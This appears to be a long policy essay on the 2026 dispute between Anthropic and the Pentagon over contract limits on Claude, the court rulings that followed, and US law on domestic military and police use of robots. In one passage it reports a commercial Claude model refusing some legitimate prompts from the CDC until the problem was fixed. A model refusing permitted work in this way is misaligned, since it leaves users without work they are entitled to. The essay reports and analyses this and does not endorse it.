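Hegseth turned the request into general policy on 9 January 2026. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued that day, he called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that a model does what people intend.

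Under an "any lawful use" clause, the military may use the supplier's product for any purpose the law does not forbid, and the supplier sets no further limits. The military's own lawyers are the first to decide what the law allows.

### The deadline of 27 February

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged contract drafts with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from December to early March. On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

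Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He called the two threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. The Pentagon had sent new wording overnight, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

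At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei another draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

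Anthropic and the Pentagon did not reach a deal. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude. The government later argued in court that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, probably because a judge had by then blocked the measures.

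### The lawsuits

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. It won in one and lost in the other.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures in March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael had argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But the evidence showed that once a model is on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read what users type. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

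Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors boycott the company. She emphasised that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington considered the other designation and in April refused to suspend it, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military supply during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson,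 who dissented, had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May (Whitford, 2026).

Lin's account of the motive is persuasive, because an official who expected Anthropic to sabotage its software would hardly have tried to sign a contract with it the next day. But Katsas's concern does not depend on sabotage, because a model can also refuse a legitimate request as a result of its training. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. An army has good reason to avoid software that might do this in battle. The Pentagon could not keep Claude out just by declining to buy it, because contractors build it into their own products. These are reasonable grounds for excluding Claude from defence systems, but not for forbidding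 a contractor to use it in unrelated work.

The rulings leave Anthropic partly blacklisted. The surviving designation stops contractors from using its models on defence contracts, as MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, explained. Lin's ruling lifted the wider boycott and the ban on other agencies using its models, although the government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case. In late November, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

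### What OpenAI agreed to

On the day of the blacklisting, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced its own Pentagon deal. The company said it had three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The first two sound like the limits Hegseth had just refused to accept from Anthropic, but the contract wording is different.

OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes". It bars the model from directing autonomous weapons by itself, but only where a law, a regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, does not require a human to approve each shot, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. The clause therefore mostly repeats existing restrictions. OpenAI's original wording on surveillance also relied on existing law. After criticism, the company announced in early March that it had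 added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. This is an improvement, but the word "intentional" could still allow the military to collect information on Americans while looking for something else.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited | Prohibited where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
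| Surveillance of Americans | Mass surveillance prohibited | Intentional surveillance prohibited, under wording added in March |
| How the supplier can check | It cannot see how the military uses the model | It runs the model in the cloud and screens its use |

OpenAI relies more on technical controls. It keeps its models in the cloud instead of installing them on devices such as drones, and it runs classifiers, which are programs that screen how the model is used. OpenAI says these controls let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. The Intercept (2026) replied that the public should not expect any proof. Even if a model is not installed on a drone, it could choose a target from the cloud and send the drone the coordinates.

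These controls give OpenAI more insight into military use than Anthropic ever had, and perhaps more power to interfere with it. That is odd, since the Pentagon justified blacklisting Anthropic partly by citing the risk that a supplier might interfere.

Less is publicly known about the terms other companies accepted. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) reported that GenAI.mil launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Annett and Giordano, writing for the National Defense University, noted plans to put xAI's Grok on classified and unclassified networks. Hegseth told Anthropic that his other suppliers had never raised its concerns.

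### Finding people and acting against them

Amodei had described a larger danger in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagined millions of armed drones, each controlled by its own AI and all coordinated by a more powerful one. Such a force might defeat any army, and a government could also use it to follow its citizens and suppress dissent. He mainly feared that a handful of people could operate it without anyone else's cooperation, which is also Forethought's argument about robot soldiers. He added that the American government could probably record conversations in public places legally, and that AI could use the recordings to infer most people's loyalties.

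He still wanted democracies to have strong AI-enabled defences, arguing that autocracies could otherwise defeat or intimidate free countries. He thought drones that had helped defend Ukraine might one day help defend Taiwan. He argued that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic enemies. He wanted an absolute ban on mass surveillance at home, and great caution and close oversight for autonomous weapons, possibly by other branches of government.

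Ukraine's drone production shows that the numbers in this scenario are no longer far-fetched. Coordinating them without pilots is the speculative part.

East Germany shows why the two limits belong together. Its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informants to watch some 16 million people, and knew a great deal about the opposition. But the government still depended on people to use force against its opponents. When around 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the police and soldiers waiting in the city did not attack them, and a month later the Berlin Wall was open.

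AI surveillance could replace most of the informants and the clerks who read their reports, and autonomous weapons could replace the men waiting in Leipzig. A government with only the surveillance would still need thousands of police officers willing to make arrests, and some of them might refuse or warn the people on the list. If it had only the weapons, it would not know whom to target, though it could still attack a crowd at random.

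A ban on surveillance can help prevent some uses of armed robots that a ban on fully autonomous weapons would miss. Suppose software searches phone records and messages and lists 10,000 organisers of a protest movement. One official approves the list, and robots find the people on it. Because a human selected those people, the weapons could arguably count as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons might not apply, but its limit on surveillance would have prohibited using Claude to make the list.

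### The Pentagon's arguments

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans "(which is illegal)" or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", the German broadcaster DW reported. He said the department only wanted to use AI for all lawful purposes, "a simple, common-sense request", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

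No public evidence shows that the Pentagon had asked Claude to do either thing, so Parnell may well have described its plans accurately. But a spokesman's statement does not bind the next defence secretary. It also ruled out less than it seems to, because a soldier who switches on a robot and walks away has been involved. Hegseth's January strategy included a project on AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and in September he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command. Neither proves that he wants machines to choose targets alone, but both give reason to doubt that the Pentagon will remain uninterested.

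If the Pentagon wanted neither use, it could have accepted the limits and lost little. Michael gave a practical reason for refusing. He said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. A commander would not want to have to do that during a missile attack. Amodei said Anthropic had never tried to limit Claude's use "in an ad hoc manner", and Lin found no evidence that it had sought any role in operations beyond the usage terms. Still, if a limit allows exceptions, someone has to grant them, and it is reasonable for the military to want that person in its own chain of command.

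The claim that mass surveillance is already illegal is only partly right. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a mobile phone company. But data brokers sell similar information collected by phone apps. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, told Congress that it bought such data, did not believe *Carpenter* required a warrant, and had searched the American data five times in two and a half years. Five searches are not mass surveillance, but the same legal theory would allow many more, and AI removes the practical difficulty of reading the results.

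The Pentagon's strongest argument is about democracy. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said that "unelected tech executives" would not decide the fate of the armed forces. Thayer (2026) makes the point more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump. He writes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military faces uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Skydio's chief executive has made a similar argument about armed drones. Nobody elected Amodei, and another executive with different politics might refuse to support a war that most voters and Congress had approved.

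But Anthropic had no veto, because the Pentagon could buy from another company and did so the same day. The elected government also includes Congress, which had not voted for "any lawful use". Hegseth introduced it by memo, and his successor could withdraw it the same way. If elected officials should decide when a machine may kill and whom the military may watch, Congress has at least as good a claim to make those decisions as a defence secretary negotiating with a supplier.

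### Anthropic's arguments

Amodei wrote that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that such weapons lacked the judgment of trained troops. Anthropic knows its models better than its customers do, so its warning deserves weight. But the company has not published error rates for Claude in choosing military targets, and it is hard to judge how much more reliable Claude would have to be.

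The judges who sided with the Pentagon also thought the technology was unpredictable. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao and Katsas saw this as a reason to let the government distrust the supplier, but it is an equally good reason not to let the model fire weapons by itself.

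The reliability argument weakens as models improve, as Amodei acknowledged, and models have improved quickly since February. He said fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. He said the Pentagon had not accepted the offer.

The argument from reliability also does not address the danger described in his own essay. Robots that often misidentified people or ignored commands would be poor tools for a coup, so the danger grows as they become more accurate and obedient. If the limit on autonomous weapons lasted only until the technology worked, it would end just as that danger became serious. The better reason for a limit at home is that too few people would be in control, however accurate the weapons become.

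Anthropic's point about gaps in the law is stronger. Amodei gave the example of the government buying records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's practice supports him. The gap is a reason for Congress to change the law, but it does not by itself show that a supplier should fill it. Anthropic answers that it was only refusing to sell its own product for that purpose in the meantime.

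### What a contract can do

The limits in Anthropic's contract were hard to enforce because the Pentagon worked in secret and Anthropic could not see how it used Claude. The government version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. If an official had used Claude to sort Americans by their politics, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

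An Anthropic executive asked one of the Pentagon's software contractors about the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael cited this as evidence that the company was hostile, although Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

OpenAI's classifiers might catch some violations but could miss others, because a request to match phone locations with a list of names may look the same whether the people are foreign spies or local protesters. If a classifier flagged a possible violation in a classified programme, OpenAI might be unable to tell the public, and its main remedy would be to stop supplying the model.

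A contract limit can still be useful because it makes clear to honest officials what they have agreed not to do and gives potential whistleblowers a specific promise to cite. But it covers only one supplier. When Anthropic refused "any lawful use", OpenAI took the work within hours. The refusal would have stopped the Pentagon only if every other capable supplier had also refused, or if Claude had been so much better that the Pentagon needed it. There were later signs of such leverage. In April, weeks after the blacklisting, senior White House officials were discussing possible collaboration on Claude Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it. That leverage would be a fragile basis for protecting the public, because it would last only as long as one company's technical lead.

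The punishment may also discourage other companies from refusing Pentagon demands. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. In its request for a rehearing, it argued that the ruling leaves American companies at risk of punishment for such refusals, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Discouraging refusals weakens one of Forethought's safeguards, which relies on suppliers that the government cannot simply command. A company with less money than Anthropic, or with more of its sales to the military, would find it harder to refuse.

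Some members of Congress have introduced bills in response to the dispute. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used. Secrecy would still make violations hard to find, but Congress can demand classified records, question officials under oath and cut off a programme's funding, none of which Anthropic could do.

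## Troops in American cities and the Posse Comitatus Act

Congress restricted policing by the armed forces in the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, but courts had rarely applied the law to a large deployment before President Trump sent troops to Los Angeles in 2025. The lawsuits over that deployment are the best guide to how American law would treat robots deployed in the same way.

### Los Angeles, summer 2025

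On 6 June 2025 federal immigration officers began a series of raids in Los Angeles and arrested 44 people on the first day. Crowds gathered to protest, and some people threw lumps of concrete at officers guarding a federal building and tried to ram its garage gate with a rubbish container. The next day, in nearby cities, protesters threw a Molotov cocktail and burned a vehicle. Judge Charles Breyer tried California's lawsuit that August. In his *Opinion Granting Injunctive Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), he found one recorded injury to an officer over the two days, a blow to the wrist, and concluded that the local police had kept control.

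On 7 June Trump placed part of California's National Guard under federal command without the consent of Governor Gavin Newsom. Defense Secretary Hegseth called up 4,000 Guard members in two batches and sent about 700 Marines. Trump relied on section 12406 of title 10 of the US Code rather than invoking the Insurrection Act. Section 12406 lets a president call up a state's Guard in an invasion or a rebellion, or when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws".

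The troops' training slides listed twelve law enforcement functions they were not allowed to perform. The Pentagon then told commanders, at first only by word of mouth, that the troops could perform four of them if they were protecting federal property, staff or functions. The four were security patrols, traffic control, crowd control and riot control. An Army representative also coached federal agencies to ask for "protection" instead of "security" when they requested troops.

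Through mid-July, troops went along on about three-quarters of the immigration agency's operations in the area. At a marijuana farm in Mecca, more than 140 miles from downtown Los Angeles, over 300 troops supported about 200 federal agents, although there was no specific threat. In Carpinteria, troops helped block a road because using more agents there would have slowed the raid.

On 7 July about 80 troops waited in military vehicles around MacArthur Park while federal officers marched through it as a "show of presence". The operation was originally planned for Father's Day, with military vehicles on the road through the middle of the park. Major General Scott Sherman, the task force's commander, objected that the park would be crowded, and a senior Homeland Security official questioned his loyalty to the country. The operation took place three weeks later with the vehicles outside the park,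 so Sherman's objection changed the plan, though it was much milder than the refusals in Seoul.

### Newsom v. Trump and Trump v. Illinois

As JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization* (2025) explained, California's lawsuit raised two separate questions: whether Trump could take over the Guard, and whether the troops broke the Posse Comitatus Act once they were in the city.

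Breyer ruled the takeover illegal within days. The Ninth Circuit suspended his order a week later in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), because it gave the president wide deference and accepted that protesters had interfered with federal officers. Trump later ordered Guard troops to Portland and Chicago, and Oregon and Illinois sued too.

In a preliminary decision on 23 December 2025, the Supreme Court refused by six votes to three to let the Chicago deployment go ahead. It read "regular forces" in section 12406 to mean the US military, according to Law Dork's *Supreme Court, on a 6-3 vote, rejects Trump's effort*, and not civilian officers, as the government had argued. The president can therefore probably use that part of the section only where he could lawfully send the military to enforce the law and the military would not be enough. Richardson (2025), in *Supreme Court Won’t Let Trump Deploy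 National Guard in Illinois*, quotes the majority's finding that the government had "failed to identify a source of authority" for using the military to enforce the law in Illinois.

Trump then withdrew the troops from the three cities but promised to come back, "perhaps in a much different and stronger form", Just Security reported. The government dropped its appeals over Illinois and Portland. California insisted on a decision, and on 23 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit held, by two votes to one, that the federal takeover of the National Guard in Los Angeles was probably illegal (*Federal Appeals Court Rules Trump's National Guard Deployment to LA Was Unlawful*, 2026). In *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, the law professor Somin (2026) noted that the ruling had little immediate effect because the troops had left months earlier. But he thought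 it was important because the court gave the president only limited deference and defined "rebellion" narrowly.

Breyer ruled in September 2025 that the Pentagon had deliberately and systematically broken the Posse Comitatus Act. He ordered it to stop using troops in California for arrests, searches, patrols, traffic control and similar work. The Ninth Circuit suspended that order too, so the most detailed ruling on what soldiers may do in an American city is not in force. In January, the court's *Order* (2026) put the appeal on hold until the related cases were over, and there was no public sign of a decision by early December.

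### What the Posse Comitatus Act forbids

The Brennan Center's *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained* describes a posse comitatus as a group of people whom a sheriff summoned to help suppress lawlessness. The Act makes it a crime to wilfully use "any part of" the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force as a posse comitatus "or otherwise to execute the laws", except where the Constitution or Congress expressly authorises it. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and a fine.

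Southern Democrats pushed for the Posse Comitatus Act after federal troops guarded polling places in 1876 so that newly freed black men could vote. Their motives were largely racist, but the bill's sponsor, William Kimmel of Maryland, also made an argument close to Forethought's. He warned that a president might bring the whole army under his control, provoke resistance and "in the name of order substitute his will for law".

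The Act covers active-duty forces and the National Guard under federal command. It does not cover Guard troops under a governor, because they are then a state militia and not part of the Army. This holds even when the federal government pays for them. The Act therefore did not apply when Tennessee's governor sent Guard troops to Memphis at Trump's request in October 2025. The president always commands the Guard in Washington, D.C., which has no governor, but the Justice Department has long treated that force as a militia that can help the police. Trump deployed it in August 2025.

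Courts decide whether the military has gone too far by asking whether it exercised compulsory power over the public, took a direct and active part in enforcing the law, or took over so much of the work that it came to "pervade the activities of civilian authorities". Holding an FBI prisoner on a Navy ship was acceptable. Breyer thought the roadblocks and perimeters around Los Angeles went too far, partly because the troops sometimes outnumbered the agents. But he excused a Marine who had handcuffed a veteran for about 25 minutes at a federal building, because the incident was isolated and the Marine handed the man over as soon as he could.

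No one is known to have been convicted under the Act in almost 150 years. The prosecutors work for the government whose orders they would have to challenge, and the president can pardon anyone they convict. Breyer allowed California to sue for an injunction instead. The government's *Brief for Appellants* (Shumate, McArthur and colleagues, 2025) argued that no court had ever enforced the Act in a civil case and that only Congress could create a right to sue. This is a reasonable reading of the text, since the Act mentions only criminal penalties. If the government wins, though, a state that faces an illegal deployment may have to rely on the administration to prosecute its own officials.

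The Brennan Center concludes that norms and historical practice protect the principle behind the Act more than its text does. Military staff learn those norms. William Harrington, a senior Army official, testified that everyone he knew at the headquarters in charge understood that the Act applied. A robot would follow whatever rules its programmers gave it. They could easily program in the twelve forbidden functions from the training slides and later remove four of them. In Los Angeles, that change passed down a chain of command, and witnesses described it at trial. A software update could involve fewer people, although it might give a court a more exact record if the court could obtain it.

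### The Insurrection Act

The main exception to the Posse Comitatus Act is the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use troops at home on three grounds. He may send them when a state's legislature or governor asks for help against an insurrection. He may act without such a request when he considers that obstruction or rebellion makes it "impracticable" to enforce federal law through the courts, or when violence or conspiracy deprives people of constitutional rights and the state cannot or will not protect them. He must first order the people involved to disperse. The troops can then do police work, including making arrests.

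Dwight Eisenhower used the Insurrection Act in 1957 to enforce school desegregation in Little Rock, Arkansas, against the governor's wishes. The last president to invoke it before 2025 was George H. W. Bush, who sent troops to the Los Angeles riots of 1992 at the governor's request. The Little Rock case is a good argument for keeping some version of the law, because a state may itself violate people's rights.

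The Insurrection Act does not define "insurrection", set a time limit or require a vote in Congress. Breyer said it still contained meaningful guardrails, since it presumes that state and local officers can cope. But the president decides whether they can, and in 1827 the Supreme Court said this kind of judgment belonged to him alone. A 1792 version required a judge to find first that the ordinary courts could not enforce the law. In *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and the Statutory History*, Braver (2026) argues that any court deciding whether to defer to the president must take the law's history into account. The October ruling on Los Angeles may encourage judges to look more closely, but it concerned section 12406, which lacks the words "whenever the President considers".

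According to Just Security, the Supreme Court left open another route, in which a president could send active-duty troops and claim inherent constitutional authority to protect federal staff and property. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result in the Illinois case, warned that the majority's reasoning might lead presidents to use the regular military more and the Guard less. The regular military would have most of the robots.

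### Three ways to put a robot on the street

If the Army repeated the MacArthur Park operation with 80 four-legged robots in place of the 80 soldiers, the robots would block the road, turn drivers back and film the crowd. No court is known to have decided such a case, so its legality has to be judged from the wording of the laws and from older rulings on soldiers and equipment. A post on police drones published by Stanford CIS (2012), a centre for internet law, described the Posse Comitatus Act as a limit on military personnel. Its author knew of no ban on using technology of military origin at home.

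Section 272 of title 10 lets the defense secretary make military equipment available to federal, state or local law enforcement officials. Section 275 requires the secretary to issue regulations to keep any "member" of the armed forces, a term that does not include robots, from participating directly in a search, seizure, arrest or similar activity as part of such help.

The Posse Comitatus Act applies most clearly when soldiers operate the robots, because each operator is part of the Army. A soldier who blocks a road with a robot exercises the same power over drivers as one who blocks it with a Humvee. The operator's distance should not matter. In *United States v. Dreyer* (2015), a Navy investigator in Georgia had used software to search computers throughout Washington state for child pornography. The Ninth Circuit held that he had broken the limits on military involvement in policing,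 although he was a civilian and never went near the suspects. The government could still argue, as it did about the troops in Los Angeles, that the robots were only protecting federal agents.

Section 272 permits the military to lend robots to police, and no soldier takes part if a police officer operates the machine. In 1975, in a case about the siege at Wounded Knee, South Dakota, a federal judge held that the Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of troops but not the loan of military equipment. The Army may also train the officers and maintain the robots. It would come closer to violating the Act if its own staff steered the robots or if its software selected whom to stop.

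A city police chief answers to a mayor, which gives some protection against a president who wants to use borrowed robots for his own ends. But section 272 also covers federal agencies, so the Pentagon could lend the robots to the immigration agency, whose officers answer to the president. In Carpinteria the agents needed soldiers because they had too few people to block the road quickly. With borrowed robots they could have blocked the road themselves, and the Posse Comitatus Act would probably not have applied.

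**The robots run autonomously under a remote commander.** An officer in Colorado orders the 80 robots to keep the road clear and lets their software decide whom to stop. The government might cite the Wounded Knee ruling to argue that a robot is equipment, not "part of the Army". That argument seems weak, because the Army has not handed the robots to anyone, and the officer using them to enforce the law is part of the Army. If the Act did not apply, a president could avoid it by replacing soldiers with machines. Breyer rejected another reading partly because it would have left the Act useless.

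Section 275 is harder to apply. If a robot pins a man against a wall, the officer in Colorado may not know the man exists, so it is unclear whether a "member" took a direct part in seizing him. Wilfulness would also be hard to prove, because the officer could say that he ordered only protection and that the software made a mistake. A court might treat one such mistake as an isolated incident, like the handcuffing of the veteran, but it should not do so if 80 robots make the same mistake all summer.

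| Who controls the robots | Posse Comitatus Act | Section 275 | Likely result without an exception such as the Insurrection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers, remotely | Applies | Applies to the soldiers | Illegal if they police the public; disputed if they only protect federal staff |
| Police or federal agents who borrow them | Probably does not apply | Does not apply if no soldier takes part | Legal, if the agency obeys the Constitution and its own rules |
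| Software, under a remote military commander | Probably applies to the commander | Unclear | Probably illegal, but difficult to prove |

If the president validly invokes the Insurrection Act, soldiers may operate robots for police work and commanders may send autonomous ones. Armed autonomous robots would still need senior review under Directive 3000.09.

### Surplus equipment for the police

Police can also receive military robots permanently. Through the 1033 programme, which Congress created in the 1990s, the Pentagon gives surplus equipment to law enforcement agencies, which pay mainly for shipping and upkeep. The equipment transferred so far originally cost the military more than $7 billion. Most of it is ordinary, such as clothing and office furniture, but it has also included rifles, armoured vehicles and bomb-disposal robots. The Pentagon keeps ownership of the most sensitive items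 and can take them back.

The military avoids storing or scrapping surplus equipment, and a small police department can get a robot it could never afford. Bomb disposal is the best example of the benefit, because the robot takes a risk that would otherwise fall on an officer. The concern is that departments acquire equipment because it is free and then find uses for it. If the Army buys ground robots in the numbers Ukraine does, it will eventually have thousands of old ones to give away.

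Controls on the programme have changed with each administration. President Obama restricted some transfers in 2015, President Trump lifted the restrictions in 2017, and President Biden brought several back in 2022. Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025. Congress set a firmer limit in the defence act for 2021, which bars the transfer of weaponised drones and weaponised tracked combat vehicles. This limit may not cover a four-legged robot with a rifle, which has no tracks and which most people would not call a drone. It also does not stop a department from arming a robot that it received unarmed.

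Oversight has been uneven too. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, invented a police agency, applied to the programme in its name and received more than 100 controlled items worth about $1.2 million, including night-vision goggles and simulated pipe bombs. The Pentagon tightened its checks afterwards.

### Protection or policing

The government's best argument for sending troops is that federal officers have a right to do their jobs without being attacked. In Camarillo, on 10 July 2025, a crowd threw rocks at agents raiding a cannabis farm and damaged their vehicles with a makeshift spike strip. The agents called for help, and about 80 troops helped close the surrounding roads. Shumate and colleagues argue that soldiers who protect agents during an arrest are not making the arrest, just as the Secret Service does not exercise the president's powers by guarding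 the president. They cite two cases in which the Ninth Circuit allowed the Navy to provide "logistical support and backup security" for drug seizures at sea.

The comparison with the Secret Service fits when troops stand outside a federal building. It is less convincing when they close a public road, because they are then giving orders to the people they turn away. It does not fit Mecca, where there was no specific threat. At MacArthur Park, planners rated the operation as high-risk for the federal officers because of likely crowds and possible gang members, but they saw little risk in not holding it. Breyer objected that many federal employees face some risk, so a general power to protect them would let troops accompany almost any of them anywhere.

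Civil-liberties groups worry most about routine use of troops at home. The ACLU (2025) welcomed the Illinois decision and called domestic deployments "rare and exceptional". Breyer warned of a "national police force with the President as its chief". Soldiers train mainly to fight enemies, and their presence can frighten people away from lawful protest. Evidence at the trial showed that the troops in Los Angeles discouraged the public from engaging with immigration officers. This can prevent attacks on officers, but it can also keep peaceful protesters at home.

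Robots would affect both sides of this argument. A robot could guard a garage gate without a gun and take a lump of concrete that might otherwise hit a soldier. It also could not panic. At Kent State University in 1970, Ohio National Guard troops under the governor's command fired into a crowd of students and killed four. But robots would also make it easier to keep a force on the streets. The Pentagon estimated that the Los Angeles deployment would cost $134 million for 60 days, much of it for housing, feeding and moving troops who had jobs and families elsewhere. Robots need maintenance and electricity, but they have no jobs or families to return to.

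Some domestic uses have little to do with policing. The Guard regularly helps after floods, fires and hurricanes, and in 1970 President Nixon used it to move mail during a postal strike. Robots that search collapsed buildings or carry sandbags do not enforce any law, so the Posse Comitatus Act does not restrict them. Federal law also lets the Pentagon disable or destroy drones that threaten certain military sites in the United States, and an automatic interceptor may be the only defence fast enough to stop a swarm. A total ban on armed robots at home would forbid that interceptor, while a ban only on robots that target people would allow it, though the falling wreckage could still hurt someone.

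### Reforming the law

Most reform proposals would restrict a president's power to use troops at home and make it easier for Congress or the courts to stop a deployment. In *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work*, McCord (2026) calls for one modern statute, with enforceable limits and judicial review, to replace the current collection of old laws. In 2024 a bipartisan group of former officials and scholars convened by the American Law Institute proposed narrower grounds for invoking the Insurrection Act, prompt reports to Congress and a 30-day limit on deployments unless Congress approved more time. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, introduced a bill with a similar aim in 2025.

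These changes would also restrict soldiers' use of robots, but they would leave the gaps described in the robot cases above. Congress could close the easiest one by stating that "any part" of the armed forces includes machines and software under their control. To address loans of robots, it would have to extend section 275 beyond a "member" or forbid the Pentagon to lend robots for use against people. Otherwise the president could have the Army lend its robots to federal agents without deploying any soldiers.

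If Congress restricted armed robots only in the Posse Comitatus Act, the restriction would lose its effect once a president invoked the Insurrection Act, so the Insurrection Act needs its own rule. Congress could ban armed robots from domestic deployments, or require one human operator for each robot and forbid the robots to fire autonomously. The second version would let soldiers send a robot into a building where a gunman was waiting, but would still force a president to find hundreds of willing operators for a large operation. Either version should exempt bomb disposal, rescue work and defence against drones.

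Some people would object that a president facing a real insurrection should be able to use the best equipment available. That would be right in a rebellion on the scale of the Civil War, and Congress could vote to authorise it. A sudden attack on Congress itself is harder to plan for, because its members might be unable to meet. A short emergency exception would cover that case, but a president planning a coup would try to use it too. The exception should therefore expire within days and require the agreement of someone the president cannot dismiss, such as a panel of judges.

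## Armed police robots in Dallas and San Francisco

The Posse Comitatus Act does not restrict city police. In July 2016, Dallas police became the first in the country known to have killed a suspect with a robot, using a machine built for bomb disposal. In 2022, San Francisco gave its police permission to do the same, then withdrew it a week later.

### The siege at El Centro College

On the evening of 7 July 2016, hundreds of people marched through central Dallas to protest against police killings of Black men in Louisiana and Minnesota. Just before 9 p.m., Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army veteran in body armour, got out of a parked car and began shooting at the officers protecting the march. He killed five officers and wounded nine others and two civilians, according to *Timeline*, published by the police trade news site Police1.

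Officers wounded Johnson and followed his trail of blood to an upper floor of El Centro College, where a SWAT team cornered him in a hallway. Larry Gordon, a police negotiator, talked to him for about four hours. Johnson refused to surrender, said he was prepared to die and falsely claimed to have planted bombs around the city centre. He and the police exchanged more than 200 rounds during the standoff.

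Commanders considered waiting Johnson out, approaching from above and using specialised weapons, but thought each option too dangerous. Police chief David Brown then authorised officers to attach about a pound of C-4 plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot. At about 1:28 a.m. Senior Corporal Jeremy Borchardt drove the robot down the hallway by remote control, and police detonated the explosive, killing Johnson.

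Humans made every decision, from the choice of method to the detonation, so a law against autonomous weapons would not have applied.

Brown defended the decision a few days later, saying that Johnson had "already killed us in a grave way", according to DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016). CBS News' *Timeline of July 7 Dallas Police Ambush* reported that the investigation was still open a year after the attack and that the police had published no official account. Prosecutors then took the case to a grand jury, as they must with every police shooting, and in January 2018 it declined to charge the officers. The authorities withheld the ballistic reports and the transcripts of the negotiations, according to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018).

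A grand jury meets in secret and decides only whether the evidence justifies a criminal charge, not whether police should use a robot to kill again. The first police killing by robot therefore produced no public findings that other departments could use.

### When police may kill

American courts judge police force under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures. *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) concerned a Memphis officer who shot Edward Garner, an unarmed 15-year-old, as he climbed a fence to flee a burglary. The Supreme Court held that police may not kill someone merely to stop him from getting away. They need probable cause to believe the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to the officer or others, and they should give a warning if they can.

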